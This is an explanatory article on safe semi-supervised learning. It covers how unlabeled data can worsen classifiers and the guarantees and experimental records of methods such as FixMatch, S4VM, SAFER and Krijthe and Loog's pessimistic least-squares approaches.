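# Safe semi-supervised learning: methods meant never to do worse than training on labeled data alone

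## How unlabeled data can make a classifier worse

In semi-supervised learning, a model trains on a small set of labeled examples and a larger set of unlabeled ones. The model is usually a classifier, which assigns an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "horse". Labels are expensive because people have to supply them, and labeling a medical scan may require a radiologist. Unlabeled photographs cost very little to collect. If the unlabeled examples show how the data are arranged, a classifier may need far fewer labels to reach the same accuracy.

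Using unlabeled data sometimes produces a worse classifier than ignoring it. Safe semi-supervised learning methods are intended never to do worse than the labeled-only baseline, which is the same model trained on the labeled examples alone. Some papers call this the "supervised baseline" and others the "complete case". Papers also differ a good deal in what they mean by "worse".

*Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (Mey and Loog, 2020) describes the textbook setting, in which the learner has n labeled examples (x, y) and m unlabeled examples x, all drawn independently from one distribution P. The learner's task is to pick a function with low risk from a family of candidates. The risk is the expected loss on a fresh draw from P. If the loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one, the risk is the error rate.

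Unlabeled examples provide information about P(x), the distribution of inputs, but by themselves provide none about P(y | x), the probability of each class given an input. To learn about P(y | x) from P(x), a method has to assume some link between them. One common assumption is that inputs close together usually share a class. Another is that the boundary between two classes runs through a region with few inputs. Mey and Loog state that adding unlabeled data may lower performance when the assumption fails.

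### The training objective

Many deep-learning methods for this setting leave the neural network as it is and add one term to the quantity that training minimizes:

ℓ = ℓₛ + λℓᵤ

Here ℓₛ is the ordinary loss on the labeled examples, usually the cross-entropy, which for a single example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The term ℓᵤ depends on the unlabeled examples, and the weight λ sets how much it counts. Setting λ = 0 gives the objective of the labeled-only baseline, so a practitioner who distrusts the unlabeled data can always fall back on that baseline. It is hard to know when to do so, because the evidence would have to come from labels, which are scarce.

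Most versions of ℓᵤ are based on consistency regularization and pseudo-labeling. Consistency regularization penalizes the model for changing its prediction when an input is altered slightly, such as by shifting an image a few pixels or adding noise. The penalty needs no label because it compares two of the model's own outputs. Pseudo-labeling treats the model's prediction on an unlabeled example as the true label and trains on it. Implementations normally keep a pseudo-label only if its probability exceeds a threshold.

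Neither idea is guaranteed to help, even when the unlabeled data are of the right kind. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents of points, only a few of them labeled. Consistency regularization correctly placed the boundary in the gap between the crescents. Entropy minimization, a close relative of pseudo-labeling that rewards confident predictions on every unlabeled input, produced a boundary that cut through the crescents and wound around individual points, yet the resulting classifier was extremely confident everywhere.

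Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined consistency regularization with pseudo-labeling in a short recipe. Each training step uses 64 labeled images and 448 unlabeled ones. The model first processes a weakly altered copy of each unlabeled image, flipped left to right half the time and shifted by up to 12.5% (on one dataset, of house numbers, they left out the flip). This gives a probability for each class. If the largest probability is at least τ = 0.95, its class becomes the pseudo-label; if not, the image contributes nothing at this step. The model then processes a heavily distorted copy of the same image, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the pseudo-label and this second prediction. In symbols,

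ℓᵤ = (1/N) Σ 1[max q ≥ τ] · H(q̂, p)

where N is the number of unlabeled images in the step, q the prediction on the weakly altered copy, q̂ the class with the highest probability in q, p the prediction on the distorted copy and H the cross-entropy. The factor 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not. Because the sum is divided by N, with the dropped images included, ℓᵤ starts small and grows as the model becomes more confident. Earlier methods raised λ by hand over the course of training, and Sohn and colleagues found that FixMatch did not need this.

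The recipe works very well on the usual benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, FixMatch reached an error rate of about 5% with only 250 labels. In tests on one set of 250 labels, a threshold of 0.95 gave the lowest error, 0.97 and 0.99 did about as well, and a low threshold reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points. Sohn and colleagues concluded that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their number. But every unlabeled image in that test belonged to one of the ten classes, so there was always a correct label to choose.

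### A truck among six animals

Suppose now that the labeled images show six animals: bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse. These are the seen classes, meaning the classes that occur among the labels. The unlabeled images come from a wider source and include an image of a truck, which belongs to an unseen class. The truck image is an out-of-distribution (OOD) example because it comes from outside the distribution of the labeled data.

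The last layer of the network turns any image into six scores, one per animal. A function called the softmax converts the scores z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the truck gets a score of 5.1 for "horse" and 0 for each of the other five classes. Since exp(5.1) is about 164, the probability of "horse" is 164 / (164 + 5), or 0.97. That passes the 0.95 threshold, so "horse" becomes the truck's pseudo-label. If the distorted copy gets a probability of only 0.60 for "horse", its loss is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. The training step reduces that loss by changing the weights to raise this image's "horse" score and lower the other five. The next time the truck is used in training, it will probably pass the threshold by a wider margin. Because no labeled image shows a truck, no labeled example directly corrects the mistake.

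Mistaking a truck for a horse during training can harm the classifier even if it will only ever have to sort animals, because the network computes its scores for every image from the same weights. Whatever made the truck resemble a horse, perhaps a large brown shape against a field, now counts for more as evidence of a horse. The network can then misclassify a brown dog in a field. How often this happens depends on how many trucks there are and how many of them get a confident prediction. A truck with scores of 0.5 for "horse" and 0.4 for "deer" falls below the threshold and does no harm at that step.

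A stricter threshold does not remove the problem, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If we subtract 10 from all six scores, "horse" has −4.9 and the rest have −10, but "horse" still gets a probability of 0.97. An image that fits "horse" badly and everything else worse can therefore get the same output as one that fits "horse" well. If the other five scores are equal, raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the lead "horse" needs from about 4.6 to about 6.2, but it still doesn't test whether the image is an animal.

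The softmax gives the probability of each class on the assumption that one of the six is correct. The six probabilities must add up to 1, so the classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of these". The closest it can come is one sixth for each class, but it might also give that output for a photograph too blurred to tell a cat from a frog. Nothing in FixMatch's objective pushes the output for a truck toward equal probabilities, because the losses on labeled images and on pseudo-labels both reward putting all the probability on one class.

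### The class-mismatch experiment

For years, the standard test of semi-supervised methods hid this problem. Researchers took a fully labeled dataset and discarded most of the labels, so every unlabeled image came from a class that also appeared in the labeled data. The methods do help under those conditions. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, Oliver and colleagues measured an error of 20.26% for the labeled-only baseline, 17.78% for pseudo-labeling, and 13.13% for the best combination they tried, a form of consistency regularization with entropy minimization.

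They doubted that real data would be so convenient. Their example is a classifier for the faces of ten people, trained with a few labeled pictures of each. If someone adds a large collection of unlabeled face pictures, almost all of them will show other people.

To measure the effect, Oliver and colleagues trained classifiers on the six animal classes of CIFAR-10 with 400 labels per class, 2,400 in all. The unlabeled images always came from four classes, but they varied how many of those four were among the six animals. The mismatch ratio is the share of the unlabeled data that comes from classes outside those six. At 25%, one of the four classes was not an animal; at 100%, the unlabeled images were all airplanes, cars, ships and trucks. They repeated each run five times and plotted each method's error against the mismatch ratio, with a horizontal line for the labeled-only baseline.

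When the mismatch was high enough, adding unlabeled images left the classifier worse than using none. Oliver and colleagues called this result surprising. They give no single mismatch ratio at which harm begins, and the point where it begins depends on the method and the experimental setting. They concluded that paying for more labels may be the better choice when the available unlabeled data have too little to do with the task.

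The experiment became a starting point for work on safe methods, but it is weaker evidence than it may look. Oliver and colleagues did not retune the methods' settings for the mismatched data, and they acknowledge that retuning might narrow the gap. The design also replaces seen classes with unseen ones, so the unlabeled data lose useful images as they gain unseen classes. He, Dong and colleagues (2025) identify this confound in later experiments on safe methods in *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*. Even in the 0% condition, two of the six animal classes have no unlabeled images, because the unlabeled data cover only four classes. The experiment still shows that a method can perform well on the standard benchmark and do worse than its own baseline once the unlabeled data change.

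Results without a labeled-only baseline can't show whether unlabeled data helped or hurt a classifier. Sohn and colleagues also ran FixMatch on STL-10, a dataset whose 100,000 unlabeled images include some from outside the labeled classes, and reached an error of 5.17% with 1,000 labels. This low error suggests that some contamination is tolerable. But they compared FixMatch only with other semi-supervised methods, so the results don't show how much of the accuracy came from the unlabeled images or whether the images from outside the labeled classes reduced it.

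Unseen classes are one way labeled and unlabeled data can differ. *Semi-supervised Deep Learning for Image Classification with Distribution Mismatch* (Calderon-Ramirez, Yang and Elizondo, 2022) lists three more. The classes may be the same but occur in different proportions. The inputs may look different, as when two sets of medical images come from different groups of patients. Or the labeling may shift, as when two doctors put the same X-ray in different classes. Unseen classes, also called "distractor" classes, also cause the first two differences, because a new class changes both the proportions and the look of the data.

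### Harm without unseen classes

If a model makes a false assumption, unlabeled data can make it worse even when every example belongs to a seen class and comes from the right distribution. Cozman and Cohen (2006), in *Risks of Semi-Supervised Learning*, show this with an invented population in which a baby's sex influences whether the mother craved chocolate, and the craving influences whether she gained less than 15 pounds. The task is to predict the baby's sex from the mother's craving and weight gain. The classifier wrongly assumes that craving and weight gain are unrelated once the sex is known, which is the assumption behind the naive Bayes classifier.

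With labeled data, the model's mistake does no harm. The classifier estimates that low weight gain occurs in 60% of pregnancies with girls and 25% of those with boys. Both estimates are correct, and its decisions are the best possible, with an error of 15%. Unlabeled records do not include the sex, so the fitting procedure can only match how often each combination of craving and weight gain occurs. No craving together with low weight gain occurs in 31.5% of cases, but the wrong model with the correct percentages predicts about 25%. As more unlabeled records are added, the fit closes this gap by moving the estimates to 78% for girls and 7% for boys, which reproduce the observed combinations but are wrong. For mothers who craved chocolate and gained little weight, the prediction changes from boy to girl, and the error rises to 22%.

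The same thing happens with real text. In *Semi-Supervised Text Classification Using EM*, another chapter of the same book, adding 7,000 unlabeled news articles to a naive Bayes classifier lowered accuracy in seven of ten topic categories. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 86.9% to 81.3%. The model had treated all articles outside the topic as one homogeneous class, though those articles covered up to 89 subjects. A version that split this class into several parts, with the number chosen by cross-validation, reached 91.1% in the same category. Filtering the unlabeled articles would not have corrected the model's faulty assumption.

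### What "never worse" can mean

A method that promises never to do worse than the labeled-only baseline has to fix what it measures and over which cases the promise holds. Papers use the phrase in at least five senses:

- For every possible labeling of the unlabeled data: whatever the missing labels turn out to be, the method's loss on the labeled and unlabeled examples together is no higher than the baseline's. Krijthe and Loog (2016), in *The Pessimistic Limits and Possibilities of Margin-based Losses in Semi-supervised Learning*, adopt this sense, which is transductive: it concerns the given examples and makes no promise about new ones.
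- In training loss on the labels: the model fits the labeled examples at least as well as the baseline does, whatever happens elsewhere.
- In the variance of an estimate: a quantity estimated with the unlabeled data, such as the risk, scatters no more from sample to sample than the estimate from labeled data alone.
- On average over datasets: the expected loss over many random draws of training data is no higher, though any single draw may come out worse.
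- In observed test accuracy: in the experiments actually run, the method classified held-out examples at least as well as the baseline, the comparison that He and colleagues make possible by listing a labeled-only model beside the semi-supervised ones.

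## S4VM: choosing the labeling with the best worst case

*Towards Making Unlabeled Data Never Hurt* (Li and Zhou, 2011) introduced S4VM, a safe semi-supervised support vector machine. Because it is hard to guarantee a good result for every possible labeling of the unlabeled data, S4VM's guarantee covers only a short list of plausible labelings. The method looks for the labeling that would improve most on the labeled-only baseline if the least favorable labeling on the list were the true one. If the true labeling is on the list, S4VM gets at least as many of the unlabeled examples right as the baseline.

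### Several boundaries for the same few labels

A support vector machine (SVM) sorts inputs into two classes, + and −. It computes a score f(x) for each input and predicts + if the score is positive. The boundary between the classes runs where the score is zero, and training looks for a boundary with a wide margin, which is the empty space between it and the nearest examples. The penalty for an example with label y (+1 or −1) is the hinge loss:

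ℓ(y, f(x)) = max{0, 1 − y·f(x)}

A positive example with a score of 1.5 has a loss of 0. With a score of 0.2, it is on the correct side of the boundary but has a loss of 0.8 because it is too close to the boundary.

A semi-supervised SVM treats the labels of the unlabeled examples as further unknowns and chooses them together with f. It minimizes

½‖f‖² + C₁ Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + C₂ Σ ℓ(ŷⱼ, f(x̂ⱼ))

A small first term means a wide margin. The sum weighted by C₁ covers the labeled examples, and the sum weighted by C₂ covers the unlabeled ones. Since training can give each unlabeled example whichever label has the smaller loss, such an example normally adds loss only if it lies near the boundary. Minimizing the objective therefore tends to place the boundary in a region with few examples. This helps if the true boundary also runs through such a region, which is called the low-density assumption.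 A further constraint keeps the balance of + and − labels among the unlabeled examples close to that among the labeled ones, because otherwise training could put nearly all the unlabeled examples in one class.

Several boundaries often meet these demands. Suppose the data form four equal clumps at the corners of a square, and only two points are labeled, a + in the top-left clump and a − in the bottom-right one. A vertical boundary between the left and right clumps and a horizontal boundary between the top and bottom clumps both fit the labels and run through empty space. But they give opposite labels to the top-right and bottom-left clumps, which hold half the data. An SVM trained on the two labeled points alone would draw a diagonal through those clumps and get about three quarters of the points right, whichever of the two boundaries is correct. A semi-supervised SVM gets all of them right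 if it picks the correct boundary, and half if it picks the wrong one.

The usual algorithms return only the boundary with the lowest objective value they can find. Li and Zhou argued that with so few labels, this value is a poor guide to which boundary is correct, so they kept several boundaries.

### The max-min objective

Let y_svm be the baseline SVM's labels for the unlabeled examples, and let ŷ₁, …, ŷ_T be the candidate labelings, one from each low-density boundary. S4VM scores a proposed labeling y by treating one candidate ŷ as the truth and counting two things. "Earn" is the number of examples that y gets right and the SVM gets wrong. "Lose" is the number that y gets wrong and the SVM gets right. The score is

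J(y, ŷ) = earn(y, ŷ) − λ · lose(y, ŷ)

where λ sets how heavily a loss counts against a gain. S4VM's answer ȳ is the labeling with the highest worst-case score:

ȳ = arg max over y of [min over ŷ of J(y, ŷ)]

The answer can be any assignment of + and − to the unlabeled examples, whether or not it matches a candidate.

In a small example with λ = 1 and four unlabeled points, the baseline predicts (+,+,−,−), and the candidates are (+,+,+,−) and (+,−,+,−). The table gives the net change in correct labels for four possible answers. Its last column covers a case that S4VM leaves out, in which all the baseline's labels are correct.

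| Answer | If (+,+,+,−) is true | If (+,−,+,−) is true | Worst case over the candidates | If the baseline is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip the second point | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip the third point | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Flip the second and third | 0 | +2 | 0 | −2 |

Both candidates have a + for the third point, so flipping it gains one correct label under either. The candidates differ on the second point, so flipping it too would risk losing that gain. S4VM therefore flips only the third. In the four-clump example it finds no improvement, because any change that helps under the vertical boundary does at least as much harm under the horizontal one.

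Li and Zhou's Theorem 1 states that if the true labeling y* is among the candidates and λ is at least 1, the accuracy of ȳ on the unlabeled examples is never below the SVM's. The proof takes four steps:

1. Keeping the SVM's labels earns nothing and loses nothing under every candidate, so its worst-case score is 0.
2. Because ȳ has the highest worst-case score of all labelings, its worst-case score is at least 0.
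3. The true labeling is one of the candidates, so the score of ȳ under the truth is at least its worst-case score, and hence at least 0.
4. It follows that earn(ȳ, y*) ≥ λ · lose(ȳ, y*). With λ ≥ 1, ȳ gains at least as many correct labels as it loses.

The proof uses only the fact that the worst-case score of ȳ is not negative, so any other labeling with that property is just as safe. This matters in practice because finding the best of the 2ᵘ possible labelings of u unlabeled points is an integer program, which can take very long to solve exactly. Li and Zhou let each label take any value between −1 and 1, which turns the task into a linear program, and then rounded the solution to the nearest labels. If the rounded labeling scores below the baseline, S4VM returns the SVM's labels.

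### The true labeling has to be a candidate

If the baseline was right about all four points in the example, flipping the third lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%. This does not contradict the theorem, because the correct labeling, which here is the baseline's, was not among the candidates. A larger λ would not have prevented the harm, because λ only multiplies losses and the flip causes no loss under either candidate.

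Adding the baseline's labeling to the candidates would prevent this kind of harm, but also any improvement. Changing any of the baseline's labels would reduce accuracy if those labels were true, so S4VM would always return them unchanged. Krijthe and Loog later proved a broader limit of this sort, which the next section covers.

The theorem requires one candidate to match the truth on every unlabeled example. Mey and Loog call this condition crucial and equate it with the low-density assumption, but it is more demanding, because the search can miss the true boundary even when that boundary runs through an empty region. If the truth were one of ten candidates, a person could identify it by labeling at most nine more points, each time choosing one on which the remaining candidates disagree.

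The guarantee weakens quickly if no candidate labeling is fully correct. If the closest candidate mislabels k of the unlabeled examples, the same proof shows only that S4VM labels at most 2k fewer examples correctly than the SVM. With a candidate that is 95% accurate, the bound therefore allows a drop of up to 10 percentage points. Such an assumption is also hard to test. Mey and Loog conjecture that testing it probably takes as many labels as training a good classifier from labels alone.

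### Results on 23 datasets

Li and Zhou tested S4VM on seven standard semi-supervised benchmarks and sixteen datasets from the public UCI archive, each with 232 to 1,500 examples. They used either 10 or 100 labels. On the UCI datasets they drew the labels at random and repeated each experiment 30 times; the benchmarks came with 12 fixed splits for each number of labels. They ran every method with both a linear kernel, which gives straight boundaries, and a radial kernel, which allows curved ones. They counted a difference from the baseline SVM as significant if it passed a paired t-test at the 95% level.

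The main competitor was the transductive SVM, a widely used semi-supervised SVM that gradually raises the weight of the unlabeled examples during training. Li and Zhou also tried two simpler ways of using S4VM's candidates, which were taking the one with the lowest objective value and combining them all by an equal-weight vote. The table shows how often each method was significantly worse or better than the baseline. Two kernels on 23 datasets make 46 comparisons, but the published counts add up to 44.

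| Method | 10 labels: worse | 10 labels: better | 100 labels: worse | 100 labels: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transductive SVM | 12 | 13 | 17 | 10 |
| Candidate with lowest objective | 6 | 8 | 3 | 15 |
| Equal vote of candidates | 15 | 7 | 12 | 8 |
| S4VM | 0 | 12 | 0 | 14 |

The theorem cannot explain this record, because it guarantees almost nothing when every candidate labeling is far from the true one. Li and Zhou remark that a low-density boundary seldom produced the true labeling. In their experiments, even the most accurate candidate mislabeled on average about 26% of the unlabeled examples with 10 labels and about 17% with 100.

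Li and Zhou note that their condition is sufficient but not necessary, and suggest that S4VM benefits from combining several classifiers, as ensemble methods do. Combining cannot be the whole explanation, since an equal vote of the same candidates did worse than the baseline in 15 cases with 10 labels. The comparison with the SVM's labels probably matters more. Li and Zhou set λ to 3, so S4VM accepts a loss under some candidate only if at least three gains under the same candidate offset it. When the candidates disagree, S4VM mostly keeps the SVM's labels.

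This caution limits both the harm and the benefit. On the handwritten digits in USPS, with 10 labels and the radial kernel, the transductive SVM lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 71.6%, while S4VM reached 80.1%. On the artificial dataset g241c, with the linear kernel, the transductive SVM raised accuracy from 54.5% to 78.3%, while S4VM reached only 54.6%. Averaged over all the datasets, S4VM gained 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points over the baseline, depending on the kernel and the number of labels.

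"Never significantly worse" is also a weaker result than "never worse". On a dataset of liver disorders with 100 labels and the linear kernel, average accuracy fell from 64.3% to 63.1%, which was not a significant drop under the t-test. In the abstract of a later, longer journal version, *Towards Making Unlabeled Data Never Hurt* (2015), Li and Zhou write that S4VM "rarely" performs worse than the SVM.

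### Costs and limits

Most of the computing time goes into finding the candidates. Li and Zhou wanted boundaries that have low objective values and differ from one another, and they built two versions of the search. One uses simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a set of three labelings and accepts fewer harmful changes as it proceeds. It was so slow that they ran it only on 12 UCI datasets with the radial kernel. There too S4VM was never significantly worse than the baseline, while the transductive SVM was worse on 4 datasets with 10 labels and on 7 with 100. S4VM was significantly better than the baseline on only 3 datasets with 10 labels and 1 with 100.

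The faster version, which produced the results in the table, starts from 100 random labelings. It improves each one by alternately fitting an SVM and updating the labels, then sorts the results into 10 clusters and keeps the best labeling from each. Li and Zhou found this version slightly slower than the transductive SVM. It can still require many SVM fits. In the source code of RSSL, an R package that includes a port of S4VM, each start can take about 200 rounds, and every round fits an SVM to all the labeled and unlabeled data. With 100 starts, that allows about 20,000 fits in the worst case, although the starts are independent and can run in parallel.

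S4VM outputs labels for the given unlabeled examples but no rule for classifying new ones. The RSSL package's documentation, *Safe Semi-supervised Support Vector Machine (S4VM)*, warns that these labels may not correspond to any straight boundary, even with a linear kernel. The journal version of the S4VM paper added an extension for classifying new examples.

S4VM also isn't designed to handle classes that are missing from the labeled data. If + means "cat" and − means "dog", every candidate has to label a truck as one or the other, so no candidate can be entirely right and the theorem's condition fails. A large cluster of trucks may also create gaps in the data that are unrelated to the difference between cats and dogs. Guo, Zhang and colleagues, including Li and Zhou, point out in *Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning for Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data* (2020) that earlier safe methods typically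 assumed that labeled and unlabeled data came from the same distribution.

### The extension to regression

*Learning Safe Prediction for Semi-Supervised Regression* (Li, Zha and Zhou, 2017) applied the worst-case idea to regression, where a model predicts a number such as a house price. Its method, SAFER, takes the predictions of several semi-supervised models and returns the weighted average of them that is closest to the predictions of a baseline trained only on labeled data.

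Suppose two semi-supervised models predict (2, 4) and (4, 2) for two unlabeled examples, and the baseline predicts (5, 5). The weighted averages of the two models' predictions form the line segment between (2, 4) and (4, 2), and SAFER predicts the point on it closest to the baseline, (3, 3). Moving from a point outside the segment to the closest point on it reduces the distance to every point of the segment. SAFER therefore has a smaller squared error than the baseline if the truth lies anywhere on the segment. For example, if the truth is (2.5, 3.5), SAFER's squared error is 0.5 and the baseline's is 8.5.

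This condition is easier to meet than S4VM's, because the truth can be any weighted average of the candidates and doesn't have to equal one of them. The optimization is also convex, so standard software can solve it exactly. If the truth is not a weighted average of the candidates, and all values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, SAFER's mean squared error can exceed the baseline's by at most twice the average absolute gap between the truth and the best weighted average.

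Li and colleagues tested SAFER on ten datasets with 5 and 10 labels, 30 times each, against a baseline that copies the value of the nearest labeled example. SAFER was significantly better on six datasets with 5 labels and on seven with 10, and never significantly worse. Averaging the same three semi-supervised models with equal weights was significantly worse than the baseline on two datasets with 5 labels and on two with 10. *SADA* (2025) addresses how to safely combine predictions from several black-box models.

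## A proof that logistic regression and support vector machines admit no strict guarantee

S4VM's guarantee holds only if the true labeling is among its candidates. Krijthe and Loog considered the case where the missing labels could be anything. For logistic regression and the SVM, they proved that any method with a lower loss than the labeled-only baseline under some labelings of the unlabeled data has a higher loss under others. The proof does not apply to least squares classification, which uses a different loss and has safe versions.

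### The criterion

The proof concerns a linear classifier for two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. The classifier gives each example x a score s = w·x, where w is a list of weights. Training minimizes the sum of a loss φ(y·s) over the labeled examples, optionally with a penalty on large weights. The product y·s is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows with the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The SVM uses the hinge loss, and logistic regression uses φ(y·s) = ln(1 + exp(−y·s)). Both losses are decreasing, meaning a higher y·s never raises the loss.

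Let w₀ be the baseline's weights, w the weights of a new classifier, and q a labeling of the unlabeled examples. R(w, q) is the training objective over all the examples, with q filling in the missing labels. The criterion uses the difference

D(w, q) = R(w, q) − R(w₀, q)

The new classifier is safe if D(w, q) ≤ 0 for every possible q. Keeping the baseline is always safe, so the question is whether a safe classifier can also have D(w, q) < 0 for at least one q.

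Krijthe and Loog judge classifiers by their training loss, although users care about errors. They argue that a semi-supervised version of logistic regression should still try to minimize the logistic loss, only with more information. If they judged it by error rate, they might credit the unlabeled data with an improvement that came from a change of loss. For instance, a semi-supervised method could in effect replace the logistic loss with one that tracks errors more closely, but a classifier trained only on labeled data could have used that loss too. For the same reason, they use the same penalty on large weights for both classifiers.

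As with S4VM, if the baseline's predictions might all be correct, changing any of them could reduce accuracy. Requiring safety in loss instead is less restrictive, because a classifier can change its scores without changing its predictions.

### The proof for decreasing losses

Suppose that w₀ is the only minimizer of the objective on the labeled examples, and that w differs from it.

1. On the labeled examples, the objective is higher for w than for w₀ by some amount M > 0.
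2. If w gives an unlabeled example a higher score than w₀ does, the label − makes its loss at least as high as the baseline's. If w gives it a lower score, the label + does the same.
3. Give every unlabeled example the label that counts against w in this way. None of them can then offset M.
4. Under this labeling, D(w, q) is at least M, so w is not safe.

For example, suppose the baseline gives an unlabeled example a score of 0.8, and a new logistic regression raises it to 1.5. The loss falls from 0.37 to 0.20 if the true label is +, but rises from 1.17 to 1.70 if it is −. The labeling for which every such change raises the loss may be very unlikely given the labeled data, but the criterion does not take likelihood into account.

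Krijthe and Loog add that for a strictly decreasing loss, such as the logistic, w₀ does not have to be the only minimizer.

### One soft labeling that defeats every alternative

The harmful labeling in this proof depends on the new classifier. By allowing soft labels, Krijthe and Loog found a single labeling under which the baseline beats every alternative. A soft label q between 0 and 1 is the share of an example that counts as +, so the example's loss is q·φ(s) + (1 − q)·φ(−s).

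They choose q so that this loss is flat at the baseline's score, which means that the example pulls the score neither up nor down:

q = φ′(−s) / (φ′(s) + φ′(−s))

Here φ′ is the slope of the loss. For a decreasing loss, neither slope is positive, so q lies between 0 and 1. If both slopes are zero, any q will do. The baseline already minimizes the objective on the labeled examples, so they don't change it either. Training on all the examples with these soft labels therefore returns the baseline.

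For the logistic loss, the formula simplifies to q = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), which is the probability that the baseline assigns to +. A score of 0.8 gives q = 0.69. With that soft label, the example's loss is 0.62 at the baseline's score, 0.66 if the score falls to 0.2, and 0.67 if it rises to 1.5. If the baseline's probabilities are correct, any departure from them increases the loss.

For the hinge loss, the soft label q is ½ when the score is between −1 and 1, because a change in the score in that range raises the loss under one label by as much as it lowers the loss under the other. The soft label is 1 when the score is above 1 and 0 when it is below −1.

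### Why the quadratic loss is different

Least squares classification minimizes the quadratic loss (1 − y·s)². This loss is zero at y·s = 1 and rises on both sides, so it penalizes even correct predictions when y·s exceeds 1. The formula now gives q = (s + 1)/2. A baseline score of 1.5 would need a soft label of 1.25, above the maximum of 1. Lowering the score to 1 reduces the loss whatever the label is, from 0.25 to 0 for a positive label and from 6.25 to 4 for a negative one.

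A small case shows that the improvement can survive the cost on the labeled data. Suppose there is one feature, one labeled example with x = 1 and label +, and one unlabeled example with x = 1.5. The baseline fits the labeled example exactly with w₀ = 1. Lowering the weight to about 0.77 gives up a little on the labeled example and gains more on the unlabeled one:

| Classifier | Score of the unlabeled example | Total loss if it is + | Total loss if it is − |
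|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, w₀ = 1 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| New classifier, w = 0.77 | 1.15 | 0.08 | 4.69 |

The new classifier has a lower loss whichever label the unlabeled example has. But both classifiers predict + for that example, so the guaranteed reduction in loss does not improve accuracy.

When there are several unlabeled examples, their effects can cancel out, so a single score above 1 may not be enough for a safe improvement. Krijthe and Loog show that if there are at least as many unlabeled examples as features, a safe improvement exists whenever the average squared score of the unlabeled examples is above 1.

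### Methods that are safe in loss

Krijthe and Loog's general method chooses the w that minimizes the largest D(w, q) over all soft labelings q. This minimax value cannot be above zero, because the baseline's own value is zero. If the objective is strictly convex and training would not reproduce the baseline under any soft labeling, the value is below zero, and the new classifier has a lower loss than the baseline under every labeling.

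*Contrastive Pessimistic Likelihood Estimation for Semi-Supervised Classification* (Loog, 2015) had already applied this idea to models that describe the inputs as well as the classes. Such models are trained by maximizing the likelihood, which is how probable the model makes the observed data. Loog maximized the gain in log-likelihood over the baseline under the least favorable soft labels. The resulting model's likelihood is never lower than the baseline's on the labeled and unlabeled examples together, with their true labels.

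Loog proved that the gain is almost always strict for linear discriminant analysis, which models the classes as normal distributions with the same covariance. For any labeling of the unlabeled examples, the best-fitting class means, weighted by class size, average to the mean of all the examples, while the baseline's class means average to the mean of the labeled examples alone. If the features are continuous, even one unlabeled example makes these two means differ with probability 1. The baseline is then not the best fit for any labeling, and the pessimistic method improves on it.

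Two methods use the quadratic loss and start from the set of all classifiers that least squares would produce under some soft labeling of the unlabeled examples. This set always contains the "oracle", the classifier that least squares would produce if all the true labels were known.

- Implicitly constrained least squares (ICLS) picks the member of the set with the lowest loss on the labeled examples. Krijthe and Loog (2015), in *Robust Semi-supervised Least Squares Classification by Implicit Constraints*, proved that its expected loss on new data is never above the baseline's, but only for one feature, no intercept and a known distribution of inputs.
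- The projection method picks the member closest to the baseline, measured by how much the two classifiers' scores differ on all the examples. Krijthe and Loog (2016), in *Projected Estimators for Robust Semi-supervised Classification*, proved that its quadratic loss on the labeled and unlabeled examples is never above the baseline's, for any number of features and any labeling.

The proof for the projection method relies on the same geometry as SAFER. Moving to the nearest member of the set also reduces the distance to the oracle. With the quadratic loss, a classifier's total loss equals its squared distance from the oracle plus a constant, so a shorter distance means a lower loss. SAFER has to assume that the truth lies in its set, whereas the projection method's set contains the oracle by construction. However, that set also contains classifiers based on absurd labelings, which limits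 how far the method can move.

### Gains in loss and gains in accuracy

Krijthe and Loog tested the projection method on 100 random samples from each of 16 datasets. Each sample had two labeled examples per feature and 1,000 unlabeled examples. The quadratic loss on the training data fell in every sample, as they expected from the theorem. Self-learning, which repeatedly retrains a classifier on its own predictions, gave a similar loss on average but raised the loss in some samples.

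They then measured error rates by cross-validation, with five more labeled examples than features. The projection method was significantly better than the baseline on ten datasets and never significantly worse. ICLS was better on 13 and never worse, although it hasn't been proved safe in general. Self-learning was better on nine and worse on two. The table gives average error rates on five of the datasets. Its last column gives the rates for an ordinary SVM trained on the labeled examples alone.

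| Dataset | Least squares baseline | Self-learning | ICLS | Projection | SVM, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | 42% | 34% | 20% | 38% | 11% |
| Digit1 | 42% | 35% | 20% | 38% | 6% |
| Ionosphere | 28% | 24% | 19% | 22% | 20% |
| Diabetes | 31% | 34% | 30% | 31% | 36% |
| WDBC | 9% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 10% |

The largest gains are over a weak baseline. An SVM trained only on the labeled data had a lower average error than ICLS on nine of the 16 datasets. In the ICLS paper, Krijthe and Loog attribute the SVM's advantage over plain least squares to its penalty on large weights, which their least squares classifier lacked. The projection theorem also holds for a baseline with such a penalty, but smaller weights produce fewer scores outside the range from −1 to 1, and safe improvement depends on those scores.

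Average results also don't show how often a method fails in individual repeats. In the ICLS paper's cross-validation, with 100 repeats per dataset, ICLS had a higher error than the baseline in 25 repeats on the Transfusion data and 24 on Haberman, but in none on eight other datasets. On Diabetes, self-learning did worse than the baseline in 83 repeats and ICLS did worse in seven.

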